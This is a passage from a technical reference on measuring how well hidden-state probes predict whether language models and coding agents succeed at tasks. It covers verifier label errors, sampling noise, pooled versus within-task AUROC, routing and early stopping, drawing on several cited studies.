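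To address this, they compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges and average the results. The standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04 with one judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging reduces the noise from choosing a particular judge or prompt, but it does not remove errors that the judges share.

### Recovering the true success rate

A simple method from epidemiology corrects the overall success rate for wrong labels. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction based on the test's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to model judges, estimating their error rates from a smaller set of answers with trusted labels.

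The passes consist of successful runs that the verifier accepts and unsuccessful runs that it wrongly accepts, so *P* = (1 − *f*₋)π + *f*₊(1 − π). Solving for the true success rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{P-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}$$

In the hard-task example, 18% of the runs pass and both error rates are 10%, so π = 0.08/0.8 = 10%, which is correct. The result is sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates. Estimating the false-pass rate at 8% would give a π of about 12%, and estimating it at 12% would give a π of about 8%.

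Cai and colleagues apply the same algebra to individual verdicts when they train models. With both error rates at 10%, each pass counts as 1.125 and each fail as −0.125. The average is then correct, although the individual labels are no more accurate. They note that the model behind the correction doesn't hold when errors depend on the content of a response.

The formula can still give the correct overall success rate despite that violation, because it needs only the average error rates over the runs in question. In the output-limit example, the verifier wrongly fails half of all successful runs and passes no unsuccessful ones, so the formula corrects the observed 40% to 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which is the true rate. The estimate is wrong when the error rates come from a different mix of runs. If the researcher had measured the false-fail rate on a dataset where only 30% of the runs were long,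 the result would be 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

### Inverting the AUROC formula

Dividing by the factor recovers the true AUROC in the benign case:

$$A = 0.5 + \frac{A_{\text{measured}}-0.5}{1-a-b}$$

The division also magnifies sampling error. In the hard-task example it roughly doubles the width of any confidence interval.

In the MATH study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the parser passed 80.9% of the answers and the probe's measured AUROC was 0.827. The corrected AUROC depends heavily on the error rates assumed for the parser. The corrections here assume that it never passed a wrong answer. If it failed 0.4% of the right ones, as a hybrid checker did in one audit of MATH answers, the corrected AUROC is 0.83. At 4.9%, the rate for Math-Verify in the same audit, it is 0.92. At 8%, the rate for the VERL checker, it is 1.02, which is impossible. These rates were measured on another model's answers,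 so none of the results is a real correction of the study. But a false-fail rate of 8% would be hard to reconcile with errors that are independent of the probe's score.

In the output-limit example the formula returns 1.75, which is impossible, so the reader can tell that the correction has failed. In the example with easy and hard tasks, it turns the measured 0.83 into 0.97, when the true value is 0.74. This correction makes the estimate worse, but the error is harder to notice because 0.97 is a possible value.

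*a* and *b* can rarely be estimated from the verdicts alone. Menon and colleagues show that this is possible under extra assumptions, essentially that some cases are certain successes and others certain failures. The error rates can then be calculated from the highest and lowest predicted chances of passing. For example, if the false-fail rate is 10%, even a certain success passes only 90% of the time. Few probes are accurate enough to identify such cases, so most studies would need an audit.

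### Adding a small trusted sample

Prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. For a success rate, the researcher takes the pass rate over all *N* runs and adds the average error found in a random audit of *n* of them:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - v_j)$$

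Here *v* is the verdict and *y* the audited outcome, each 1 or 0. Suppose the verifier passes 60% of 10,000 runs, and an audit of 200 of them finds 18 false fails and 4 false passes. The correction is (18 − 4)/200, or 7 points, which raises the estimate to 67%. Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 for an estimate from the 200 audited runs alone. Matching that precision without the verdicts would require auditing about twice as many runs.

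This method requires the audited runs to be a random sample of the runs in question, but it works even if the errors are related to other properties of the runs. In the output-limit example, auditing only short runs would find no errors and leave the estimate at 40%.

The same idea works for AUROC in reasonably large samples. The researcher computes it on the audited runs twice, once with the audited outcomes and once with the verdicts, and adds the difference to the AUROC over all runs. With audits large enough to ignore sampling noise, the corrections give these success rates and AUROCs in the two examples:

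| | Output limit cuts off long runs | Verifier misses successes on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 80%, 0.50 | 70%, 0.74 |
| Verdicts without correction | 40%, 0.92 | 57.5%, 0.83 |
| Known error rates and the inverted AUROC formula | 80%, 1.75 | 70%, 0.97 |
| Random audit added to the verdicts | 80%, 0.50 | 70%, 0.74 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that prediction-powered inference can become biased if the trusted sample and the test data differ, while Rogan and Gladen's correction remains unbiased under the shifts the paper considers. For example, if the new tasks are harder but the verifier's two error rates stay the same, the correction still works because it uses those rates, while prediction-powered inference relies on an average error that no longer applies. If the error rates also change, both methods fail and the researcher needs a new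 audit.

### Noise in estimated success rates

When a probe's target is a success rate estimated from *K* runs, the target contains sampling noise even if the verifier is perfect. For a task with true success rate *s*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{K}}$$

At *s* = 0.5, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 0.22 with 5 runs and 0.07 with 50. With 5 runs, a model that solves a task half the time will quite often succeed in just one run or in four.

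The noise limits how well any probe can appear to do. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that predicted every rate exactly would have a correlation of about 0.85 with estimates from 5 runs, and 0.98 with estimates from 50. If the tasks are similar in difficulty, with true rates spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, those correlations fall to about 0.25 and 0.63, because most of the variation in the target is noise. A low correlation in such a dataset is weak evidence about the hidden states.

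Turning the estimates into yes-or-no labels doesn't remove the noise. If a task counts as solved when most of its runs pass, a task with a true pass rate of 0.6 gets the wrong label 32% of the time with 5 runs. Wrong labels are most common for tasks with true rates near 0.5. A good probe also gives these tasks middling scores, so the errors lower AUROC less than the same number of errors scattered at random.

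More runs reduce sampling noise but not the verifier's errors. As *K* grows, the estimated rate approaches *f*₊ + (1 − *f*₊ − *f*₋)*s* instead of the true success rate *s*. If the error rates are the same for every task, this compresses the scale without changing correlations. Errors that cluster in certain tasks do distort the correlations.

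## Probe studies that compare runs of different tasks

In most probe studies, researchers run a model on many tasks, often once each, and use the verifier to label each run as a pass or a fail. They train a probe on some of the tasks and test it on the rest. They score the probe with a pooled AUROC, which compares every pass with every fail, although almost all of these pairs come from different tasks.

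There are good reasons to compare runs of different tasks. With compute for 5,000 runs, a researcher can cover 5,000 problems once or 500 problems ten times, and the larger set gives the probe more variety to learn from. The test tasks are new to the probe, so it can't score well by memorising them. Many applications also need only one forecast per task. For example, a company that wants to send hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model can use a probe that detects only difficulty.

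### Predicting success from the prompt

The MATH result at the start of this reference comes from a larger study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. Besides Qwen's mathematics models, they tested two Qwen coding models, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings. The same parser checked the mathematics answers, and the label for code was pass-at-5 on LiveCodeBench.

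One of their datasets, E2H-AMC, has about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score estimated from the results of the students who took part. Probes on the prompt predicted this human difficulty score with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but reached only 0.40 to 0.64 when trained to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems. A classifier given only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate.

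Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human difficulty is easier to read from the hidden states than the models' success rates are. Some of the gap probably comes from the labels, because the human scores are based on many students, while the success rates are based on 50 runs per problem for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe with a correlation of 0.64 against 50-run estimates would have a correlation of about 0.55 against 5-run estimates. The probes' correlations were 0.64 for the Qwen mathematics models and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, so the number of runs may explain the entire difference.

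At every effort setting, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than human difficulty scores did. The length of the model's reasoning was a poor predictor by comparison, because the model wrote more on problems that are hard for people even when it could solve them reliably. The probe's advantage is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about what is hard for this particular model, beyond what students find hard. Because the probe used only the prompt, its predictions apply to the problem and not to a particular run.

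On LiveCodeBench, the highest score was 0.91, for a small coding model that solved 14% of the problems. But a word-based classifier reached up to 0.86 on the same benchmark, so the wording of a problem predicts fairly well whether these models will solve it.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler method on the same question. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this worked well on factual questions but gave an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They present their own trained classifiers as stronger, but these scored between about 0.63 and 0.78 on GSM8K, which overlaps with the earlier range, and the two studies used different models. Both methods seem to work less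 well on mathematics than on factual recall.

### Does more reasoning hide the signal?

The study reports that prompt probes get worse as the model reasons more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. If this held generally, the method would work poorly on the models people most want to use.

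The average covers three test sets with very different results. The table also includes E2H-AMC, which isn't part of the average. The table's last column gives an estimate of how many high-effort failures were in the probe's training data, assuming the model's accuracy on the training problems was about the same as its reported accuracy.

| Test set | Test problems | Low | Medium | High | Training failures at high effort |
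|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | about 480 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | about 270 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 | about 20 |
| E2H-AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | about 100 |

On MATH, which has by far the most data, the probe didn't get worse. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 compares 28 passes with two failures. With so few failures, the AUROC of an uninformative score would typically be about 0.2 above or below 0.5. The paper's claim that a small neural network recovers much of what the linear probe loses also depends on these two failures. The network scored 0.86 on AIME 2025 but did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

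The fall on E2H-AMC, from 0.79 to 0.69, is harder to dismiss, because nearly 500 test problems remained unsolved at high effort. A high success rate could still explain part of it in two ways. First, the probe had only about 100 failures to train on, compared with about 250 at low effort, and across the four datasets the fall was larger where there were fewer training failures. Second, label errors lower AUROC more when the model succeeds more often. If the parser marked 8% of correct answers wrong, independently of the probe's scores, that alone would lower the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.69 as the model's success rate rose from 60% to 84%. But an error rate that high is unlikely if the parser was equally accurate on both datasets. It would account for every recorded failure on MATH at high effort, which doesn't fit an AUROC of 0.86.

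Having only five runs per problem is a weaker explanation, because all three effort settings used five. It could contribute only if high effort left more problems with success rates near 50%, where a majority vote of five runs is least reliable.

The word-based classifier's AUROC on E2H-AMC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, although it uses no hidden states. So at least some of the probe's fall must come from the labels or from the problems that remain unsolved, rather than from a change in how the model represents its chances of success. Training on several thousand more competition problems, with 50 runs each at every effort setting, would show how much of the fall, if any, comes from such a change.

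### What routing saves

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options for each problem: the 7B Qwen mathematics model, the model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For a problem *x*, the router picks the option *i* with the largest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that option *i* will succeed, $\hat{c}_i$ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ at zero, the router ignores cost.

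Their headline result is that routing on MATH matches the best single model at about 70% lower cost. The comparison is with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which was by far the most expensive option:

| Choice on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High effort for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Medium effort for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
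| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Using medium effort throughout achieves most of the saving without a probe. Compared with that, the router gains 0.3 points and costs 12% less. The probes add more when accuracy matters most, as the router beat every individual model with λ at zero. On GSM8K they added almost nothing, because the Qwen model alone solved 94.5% of problems for $0.43 and the router cost $0.47 to do as well.

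### Agents: predicting the end of a long run

A probe that reads hidden states during a run can use evidence of what the model has done so far. For example, Zhang and colleagues' probe on long reasoning was most accurate just before each intermediate answer. An agent's run contains much more of this evidence because it includes the agent's actions and their results.

Mammen and colleagues tested agents on InterCode, a benchmark with 200 usable shell tasks, 1,014 database tasks and 971 Python tasks. Three coding models each made one run per task, always taking the most probable token, and succeeded on 22.5% to 71.3% of the tasks. The researchers took the last-layer hidden state at the end of each action, averaged these states over the run, compressed the average to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression probe. They left out the final "submit" action so that the probe couldn't rely on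 it.

Across the nine combinations of model and task type, this action probe had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The average token probability scored 0.45 to 0.70, and a stronger baseline, built from 48 features of how token probabilities change during the run, scored 0.58 to 0.80. The action probe beat the stronger baseline in every combination except one model's shell tasks, where only about 45 runs succeeded.

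Both baselines use token probabilities, which contain little information about the task. The hidden states come from a model that has read the task, so the action probe could outperform the baselines by detecting which database questions are hard. A probe on the prompt alone would show how much of the action probe's advantage comes from detecting difficulty. The reported scores also use the average over the whole run, so they don't show how early the probe could predict a failure.

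Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested early warnings of failure in *Doomed from the Start*. Three small models played TextCraft, in which an agent crafts an item by following recipes, and WebShop, in which it finds and buys a product that fits a request. Each model attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times each and 200 WebShop tasks four times each. A separate probe for each round predicted whether the run would fail, and each probe was scored only on tasks it had not trained on.

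For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. The signal took longer to appear on WebShop, where the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.59 in the first round and 0.90 in the third. A classifier that used only visible behaviour, such as token probabilities, text length and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round.

Ruan and colleagues infer that internal states reveal failure before behaviour does. But in the first round there is hardly any behaviour to measure, while the hidden state already reflects the task. A classifier given the recipe or the shopping request would have been a fairer comparison. Every task had several runs, so the data could also show whether the probe separates good and bad runs of the same task, but the published scores are pooled across tasks.

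The probes were good enough to save a lot of compute. At each of the first six rounds, a gate stopped the run if its predicted chance of failure was above a threshold. A successful run had to pass every gate. If two gates each let through 98% of the successful runs, 98% pass both if the gates stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched 46,656 combinations of gate settings on separate tasks for the one that saved the most compute while keeping a chosen share of all successful runs.

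When the target was to keep 90% of successes, the gates cut the number of generated tokens by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and environment. With a 95% target, the largest reduction was 45%. On average, the share of successes kept was close to the target. Replacing the probe with the behavioural classifier made the reductions smaller, in one case 10% instead of 42%.

They also calculate how much data a firm guarantee needs. Suppose that a fixed set of gates stops none of *n* successful runs in a fresh sample. The 95% lower confidence bound on the share of successes it keeps is then

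$$0.05^{1/n}$$

With 114 successes this is about 0.974, and a guarantee of 0.99 requires 299 successes. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but eight runs of one task are not independent if the task's difficulty affects them all. A sample with many runs per task therefore supports a weaker guarantee than its size suggests.

The usefulness of early stopping depends on what the probe detects. If it mostly detects hard tasks, most of the successes lost to early stopping will be rare ones on hard tasks. Restarting the same task would also help little, because the new run would get about the same probe score. Ruan and colleagues measured the tokens saved and left the value of retries to later work.

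### Verdicts in the middle of a run

A task's final verdict is a crude label for the steps that led to it. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) describe a household agent that had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It began sensibly, then invented a drawer that supposedly contained the roll, and failed. A probe trained on the final verdict would learn to classify the sensible steps as failing ones. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues instead let the agent continue several times from each step and label the step by how well those continuations turn out.

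Coding agents allow a more direct approach, because researchers can run a test suite on the program after every edit. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark that covers more programming languages. After each edit, they checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any previously passing test now failed. They labeled every hidden state with the results for the most recent edit.

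Linear probes on unseen tasks predicted whether the current program would pass its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. The best scores came from the middle layers. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50.

The shuffled labels show that the probes aren't fitting noise, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the probes detect how far a run has progressed. Each task is to fix a program that fails its tests, so all hidden states before the first edit are labeled "fail" and a pass can only appear later. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting progress, without any information about whether the code was right. Comparing only states that come after an edit, at similar points in their runs, would remove this advantage.

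Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the verdict on the program as it would be some number of steps later. For Laguna-XS.2 the results were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They interpret this as a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps, over which the agent represents programs it has yet to write. The results are also consistent with two explanations that don't involve foresight. The median run contained only two edits, so the program a few steps ahead is often the same as the current one, and predicting its verdict then takes no foresight. The AUROC also levels off after 25 steps instead of falling to 0.5, as it would if the probe were detecting task difficulty, which stays the same however far ahead the probe predicts. To show that the agent has foresight, the probe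 would have to predict the edits that change the verdict.

### New benchmarks and new languages

In all these studies, the test tasks are new but come from the same source as the training tasks. In practice, people will also use probes on other kinds of task. The best-known weakness of trained probes is that they lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* cites work on hallucinations by Orgad and colleagues as one example of researchers acknowledging this.

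Results within one field are mixed. For the 7B Qwen mathematics model, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe scored 0.79 on MATH after training on GSM8K, close to the 0.85 it reached after training on MATH itself. For the model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.52 on GSM8K, close to chance. Silva and colleagues' correctness probes scored only 0.04 to 0.09 lower when moved between the two SWE-bench datasets. But both datasets consist of repairs to real software, and a probe that tracks progress through the run would transfer just as well.

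The fullest test is *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, each wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each program with a single word, Yes or No. The probe read the hidden state just before that word. The study has two separate targets: whether the program passes its tests, and whether the model's judgement of the program is right. A judgement also counts as right when the model rejects a faulty program.

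The researchers moved probes between LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. They also moved them between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same set of problems, always testing on problems the probe hadn't trained on. For comparison they used the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to Yes for the first target and to its chosen answer for the second. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

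| Training data → test data | Program correct: probe | Program correct: confidence | Judgement right: probe | Judgement right: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
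| Same language | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Different language | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Predictions of whether the program is correct carry over to a new benchmark to some extent, but predictions of whether the judgement is right fall to about chance. Confidence needs hardly any fitting and performs almost as well when the data change. A probe trained on BigCodeBench did much worse on LiveCodeBench than confidence did. Across languages, the probe kept a small lead over confidence for this model, but for GPT-OSS-20B its AUROC for program correctness fell from 0.86 to 0.69 in a new language, the same as confidence.

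One method did better. It looks for six directions in the hidden state that control the model's Yes or No, meaning that copying them from one case into another switches the answer, and trains a probe on those alone. For Qwen3-Coder-30B's judgements in a new language, this probe scored 0.73, about 0.04 better than the best ordinary method on average. The result is promising, but the advantage didn't appear for GPT-OSS-20B or for program correctness.

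The same study explains why program correctness transfers better. The researchers trained another probe on the last token of the programming problem, before the model had written any code. On familiar languages, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B was 0.89, the same as that of the probe on finished programs, so the finished program seems to have added nothing. When the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, the probe on finished programs scored 0.55.

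For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe on the problem alone scored 0.72, well below the 0.85 for the probe on finished programs. The finished-program probe still scored 0.77 when comparing programs for the same problem, though this fell to 0.61 in a new language. So the other model's pooled score near 0.9 came almost entirely from the choice of problems, while GPT-OSS-20B's slightly lower score contained information about individual programs.

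The pooled scores alone would have suggested the opposite ranking. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they had several programs for each problem. Mammen and colleagues' data and Lugoloobi and colleagues' single-run labels both have one run per task. In such data, a probe that detects which tasks are hard can score as well as one that detects what went wrong in a run, and researchers can't tell which they have found without a second attempt at the same task.

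## Probe studies that compare repeated attempts at the same task

Repeated attempts let researchers hold the task fixed and test whether a probe can distinguish successful runs from failed ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) begins with two SWE-bench Verified tasks in Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once.

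Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. The 20 runs make 100 pairs of a pass and a fail:

| Pass from | Fail from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| easier task | harder task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| harder task | easier task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| easier task | easier task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
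| harder task | harder task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the last two rows and is 9/18, or 0.50. The predictor is good at identifying the harder task, but it does no better than chance at identifying which attempt at the same task will fail.

### Splitting the pooled score

Every pair of a pass and a fail comes either from one task or from two different tasks. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

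$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},\qquad w=\frac{\sum_u S_u F_u}{\left(\sum_u S_u\right)\left(\sum_u F_u\right)}$$

Here *S*ᵤ and *F*ᵤ are the numbers of successful and failed runs of task *u*, and *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If the data include several models, each model-task combination is a separate *u*. In the Django example, *w* is 0.18 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

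With one run per task, each task has either *S*ᵤ = 0 or *F*ᵤ = 0, so *w* is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no within-task comparisons. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same result for mathematics problems.

Repeating each task does not make *w* large. If *T* tasks all have the same mix of passes and fails, *w* is 1/*T*, whether each task has two runs or a thousand. With 500 tasks it is 0.2%, and it is smaller still if the model always solves or always fails many of them. In the agent data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was at most 0.07%, which is the source of their headline figure that more than 99.93% of pairs compare different tasks or models. (It reached 0.16% on tau2-bench, which they added as a check outside coding.)

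A probe that recognised every failing run would also rank the between-task pairs correctly, so the 99.93% figure isn't the share of a probe's performance that difficulty accounts for. But if the within-task AUROC dropped from 1 to 0.5 and the ranking of between-task pairs stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would fall by only about 0.0003. Researchers have to calculate the within-task AUROC separately to notice such a drop.

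### Why only mixed tasks count

Within-task AUROC compares passing and failing attempts at the same task, so tasks that the model always solves or always fails don't contribute to it. The usual version weights each remaining task by its number of pass-fail pairs. A task with five passes and five fails has 25 pairs, while one with nine passes and one fail has nine.

Whether a task is mixed depends partly on how often the researchers ran it. If each run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *r* runs include both outcomes is

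$$1-q^r-(1-q)^r$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent run, the chance of at least one success is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. So a task with no successes in three runs may well be one that the model can sometimes solve.

Because of this restriction, if a model fails half of its tasks on every attempt, within-task AUROC doesn't measure how well a probe detects those failures, although a monitor in daily use would encounter them often.

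Label errors can make a task look mixed when it isn't. If a model always fails a task and the verifier's false-pass rate is 2%, ten runs will include at least one false pass about 18% of the time. A probe that correctly treats all ten runs alike will then score 0.5 on that task.

### What difficulty alone can score

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues assembled repeated runs from four sources:

| Source | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed model–task combinations |
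|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 Llama-3 models | 926 (22.0%) |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 1,741 (27.6%) |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 500 (21.9%) |
| Silva and colleagues (coding) | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 203 (40.6%) |
| Silva and colleagues (coding) | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 174 (34.8%) |

A difficulty oracle scores a run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task, using no information from the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent data and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Reported AUROCs for published monitors of agent runs range from 0.85 to 0.94.

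For the within-task score, the oracle has to use the task's overall failure rate, including the run being scored, which gives exactly 0.50. Bulut explains that leaving that run out produces an odd result. On the easier Django task, a successful run has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the failed run has nine. The oracle therefore always ranks the failed run higher, and the within-task AUROC is 0, even though the neutral value is still 0.5.

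Bulut applied the leave-one-out method to 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the predictor was a single yes or no. The method's pooled AUROC was 0.873. It was 0.917 on a set of hard science questions that another model attempted 256 times each. Studies of probes that read the model's reasoning report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

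Some of this "difficulty" is probably verifier error. If the answer key is wrong, every correct attempt fails, so failures on other attempts predict the failure of a correct one. The outcomes of other attempts therefore measure how hard it is to pass the check, including the effect of any verifier fault that recurs across attempts at the same task.

The oracles show how well a predictor could do with difficulty information, but a real predictor may have much less of it. On new tasks, a classifier given only the bug report's text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 for SWE-agent and 0.616 for SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, however, the difficulty tier and domain that the benchmark's designers assigned to each task were enough to reach 0.826, while the model's identity alone gave 0.568. So the oracle's 0.945 doesn't prove that a particular probe relied on difficulty, and showing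 that would require testing the same probe within tasks.

### Early probes on coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied that test to hidden states, using the runs that Silva and colleagues had collected. They fed the recorded tokens back through the two models and cut each run after one, three, five or ten turns. At each cut, they read the hidden state at the last token the model had written, in four layers, and trained a linear probe to predict the final verdict. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

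The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. One Qwen configuration reached 0.551 and remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. No Laguna configuration remained significant. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Silva and colleagues' own probes, which predicted the verdict on the current program. That verdict is probably easier to predict than the one at the end of the run.

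Probes could read other information from the hidden states. They predicted the length of the run so far almost perfectly and identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. For Laguna, a baseline using only three measures of how long the run had lasted beat the best probe's pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, but had a within-task AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503.

A null result like this could also come from a broken pipeline. As a positive control, the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome, and the pipeline scored 1.000. With random noise and shuffled labels as negative controls, it scored near 0.5. These checks rule out gross mistakes such as misaligned labels, but they don't show that the pipeline would find a faint signal spread over many of the 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

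How faint a signal it could find depends on the amount of data. For Laguna, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true value must be at least

$$0.5 + 2.80 \times 0.0193 \approx 0.554$$

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues say that this rules out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more and leaves a value such as 0.53 possible. "Rules out" is a little strong, since one study in five would miss an AUROC of exactly 0.554, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.70 would almost certainly have been detected.

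The Laguna result also covers only runs of up to 16,000 tokens, a limit the researchers set to save memory. This left 142 of the 203 mixed tasks. The median run in Silva and colleagues' whole collection had about 36,000 tokens, so the limit may have removed many of the longer runs.

Wrong verdicts could also explain a weak result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues deliberately corrupted known fractions of the success labels in their data, retrained their predictors and measured how far the scores fell. They concluded that the mislabelling they observed was too rare to hide a within-task AUROC near 0.60. The formula for unrelated errors is consistent with this conclusion, because the wrong-pass and wrong-fail shares would have to add up to 0.9 to turn a true 0.60 into 0.51, which would make the verdicts almost uninformative. Far less mislabelling could hide a true value of 0.53.

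### An early probe on mathematics, rebuilt and taken apart

Bulut began with a pre-registered test, fixing the analysis before looking at the results. Two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each made one long run on each of 89 MATH problems. Within-task AUROC can't be computed from one run per problem, so Bulut tested whether signals from the first 512 tokens improve on a difficulty baseline.

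The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few counts of words and symbols, and which model was running. Bulut then added 15 summaries of token probabilities and hidden states. On the held-out problems, AUROC rose by 0.026, from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so it didn't meet the criterion of excluding zero. On a second target, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the added signals lowered AUROC by 0.090, and that interval also included zero.

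This is weak evidence that the early signals are useless. The main test had only 33 runs, and its interval includes a gain of 0.167, which would be large. For Gemma, the baseline was perfect on 16 runs, so no improvement was possible. The summaries also discard most of the hidden state.

The stronger evidence comes from a public collection of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut used the collection to reconstruct an experiment by Joey David (2025), who reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe on the first four tokens of reasoning. The reconstructed probe reached 0.849 when Bulut pooled eight solutions per problem.

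He then evaluated the same probe within the 22 problems whose outcomes varied enough, using all 5,632 of their solutions. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens. The pooled score fell to 0.586 at 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state still mostly reflects the prompt after four tokens, and that this information about the problem fades as the model writes.

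Bulut had to recompute the hidden states with a compressed copy of the model, so the reconstruction isn't exact. The copy's most probable next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. But the same hidden states reproduced the pooled result, so the inexact reconstruction can't easily explain why the score vanished among attempts at the same problem.

### An undetected effect is not a zero effect

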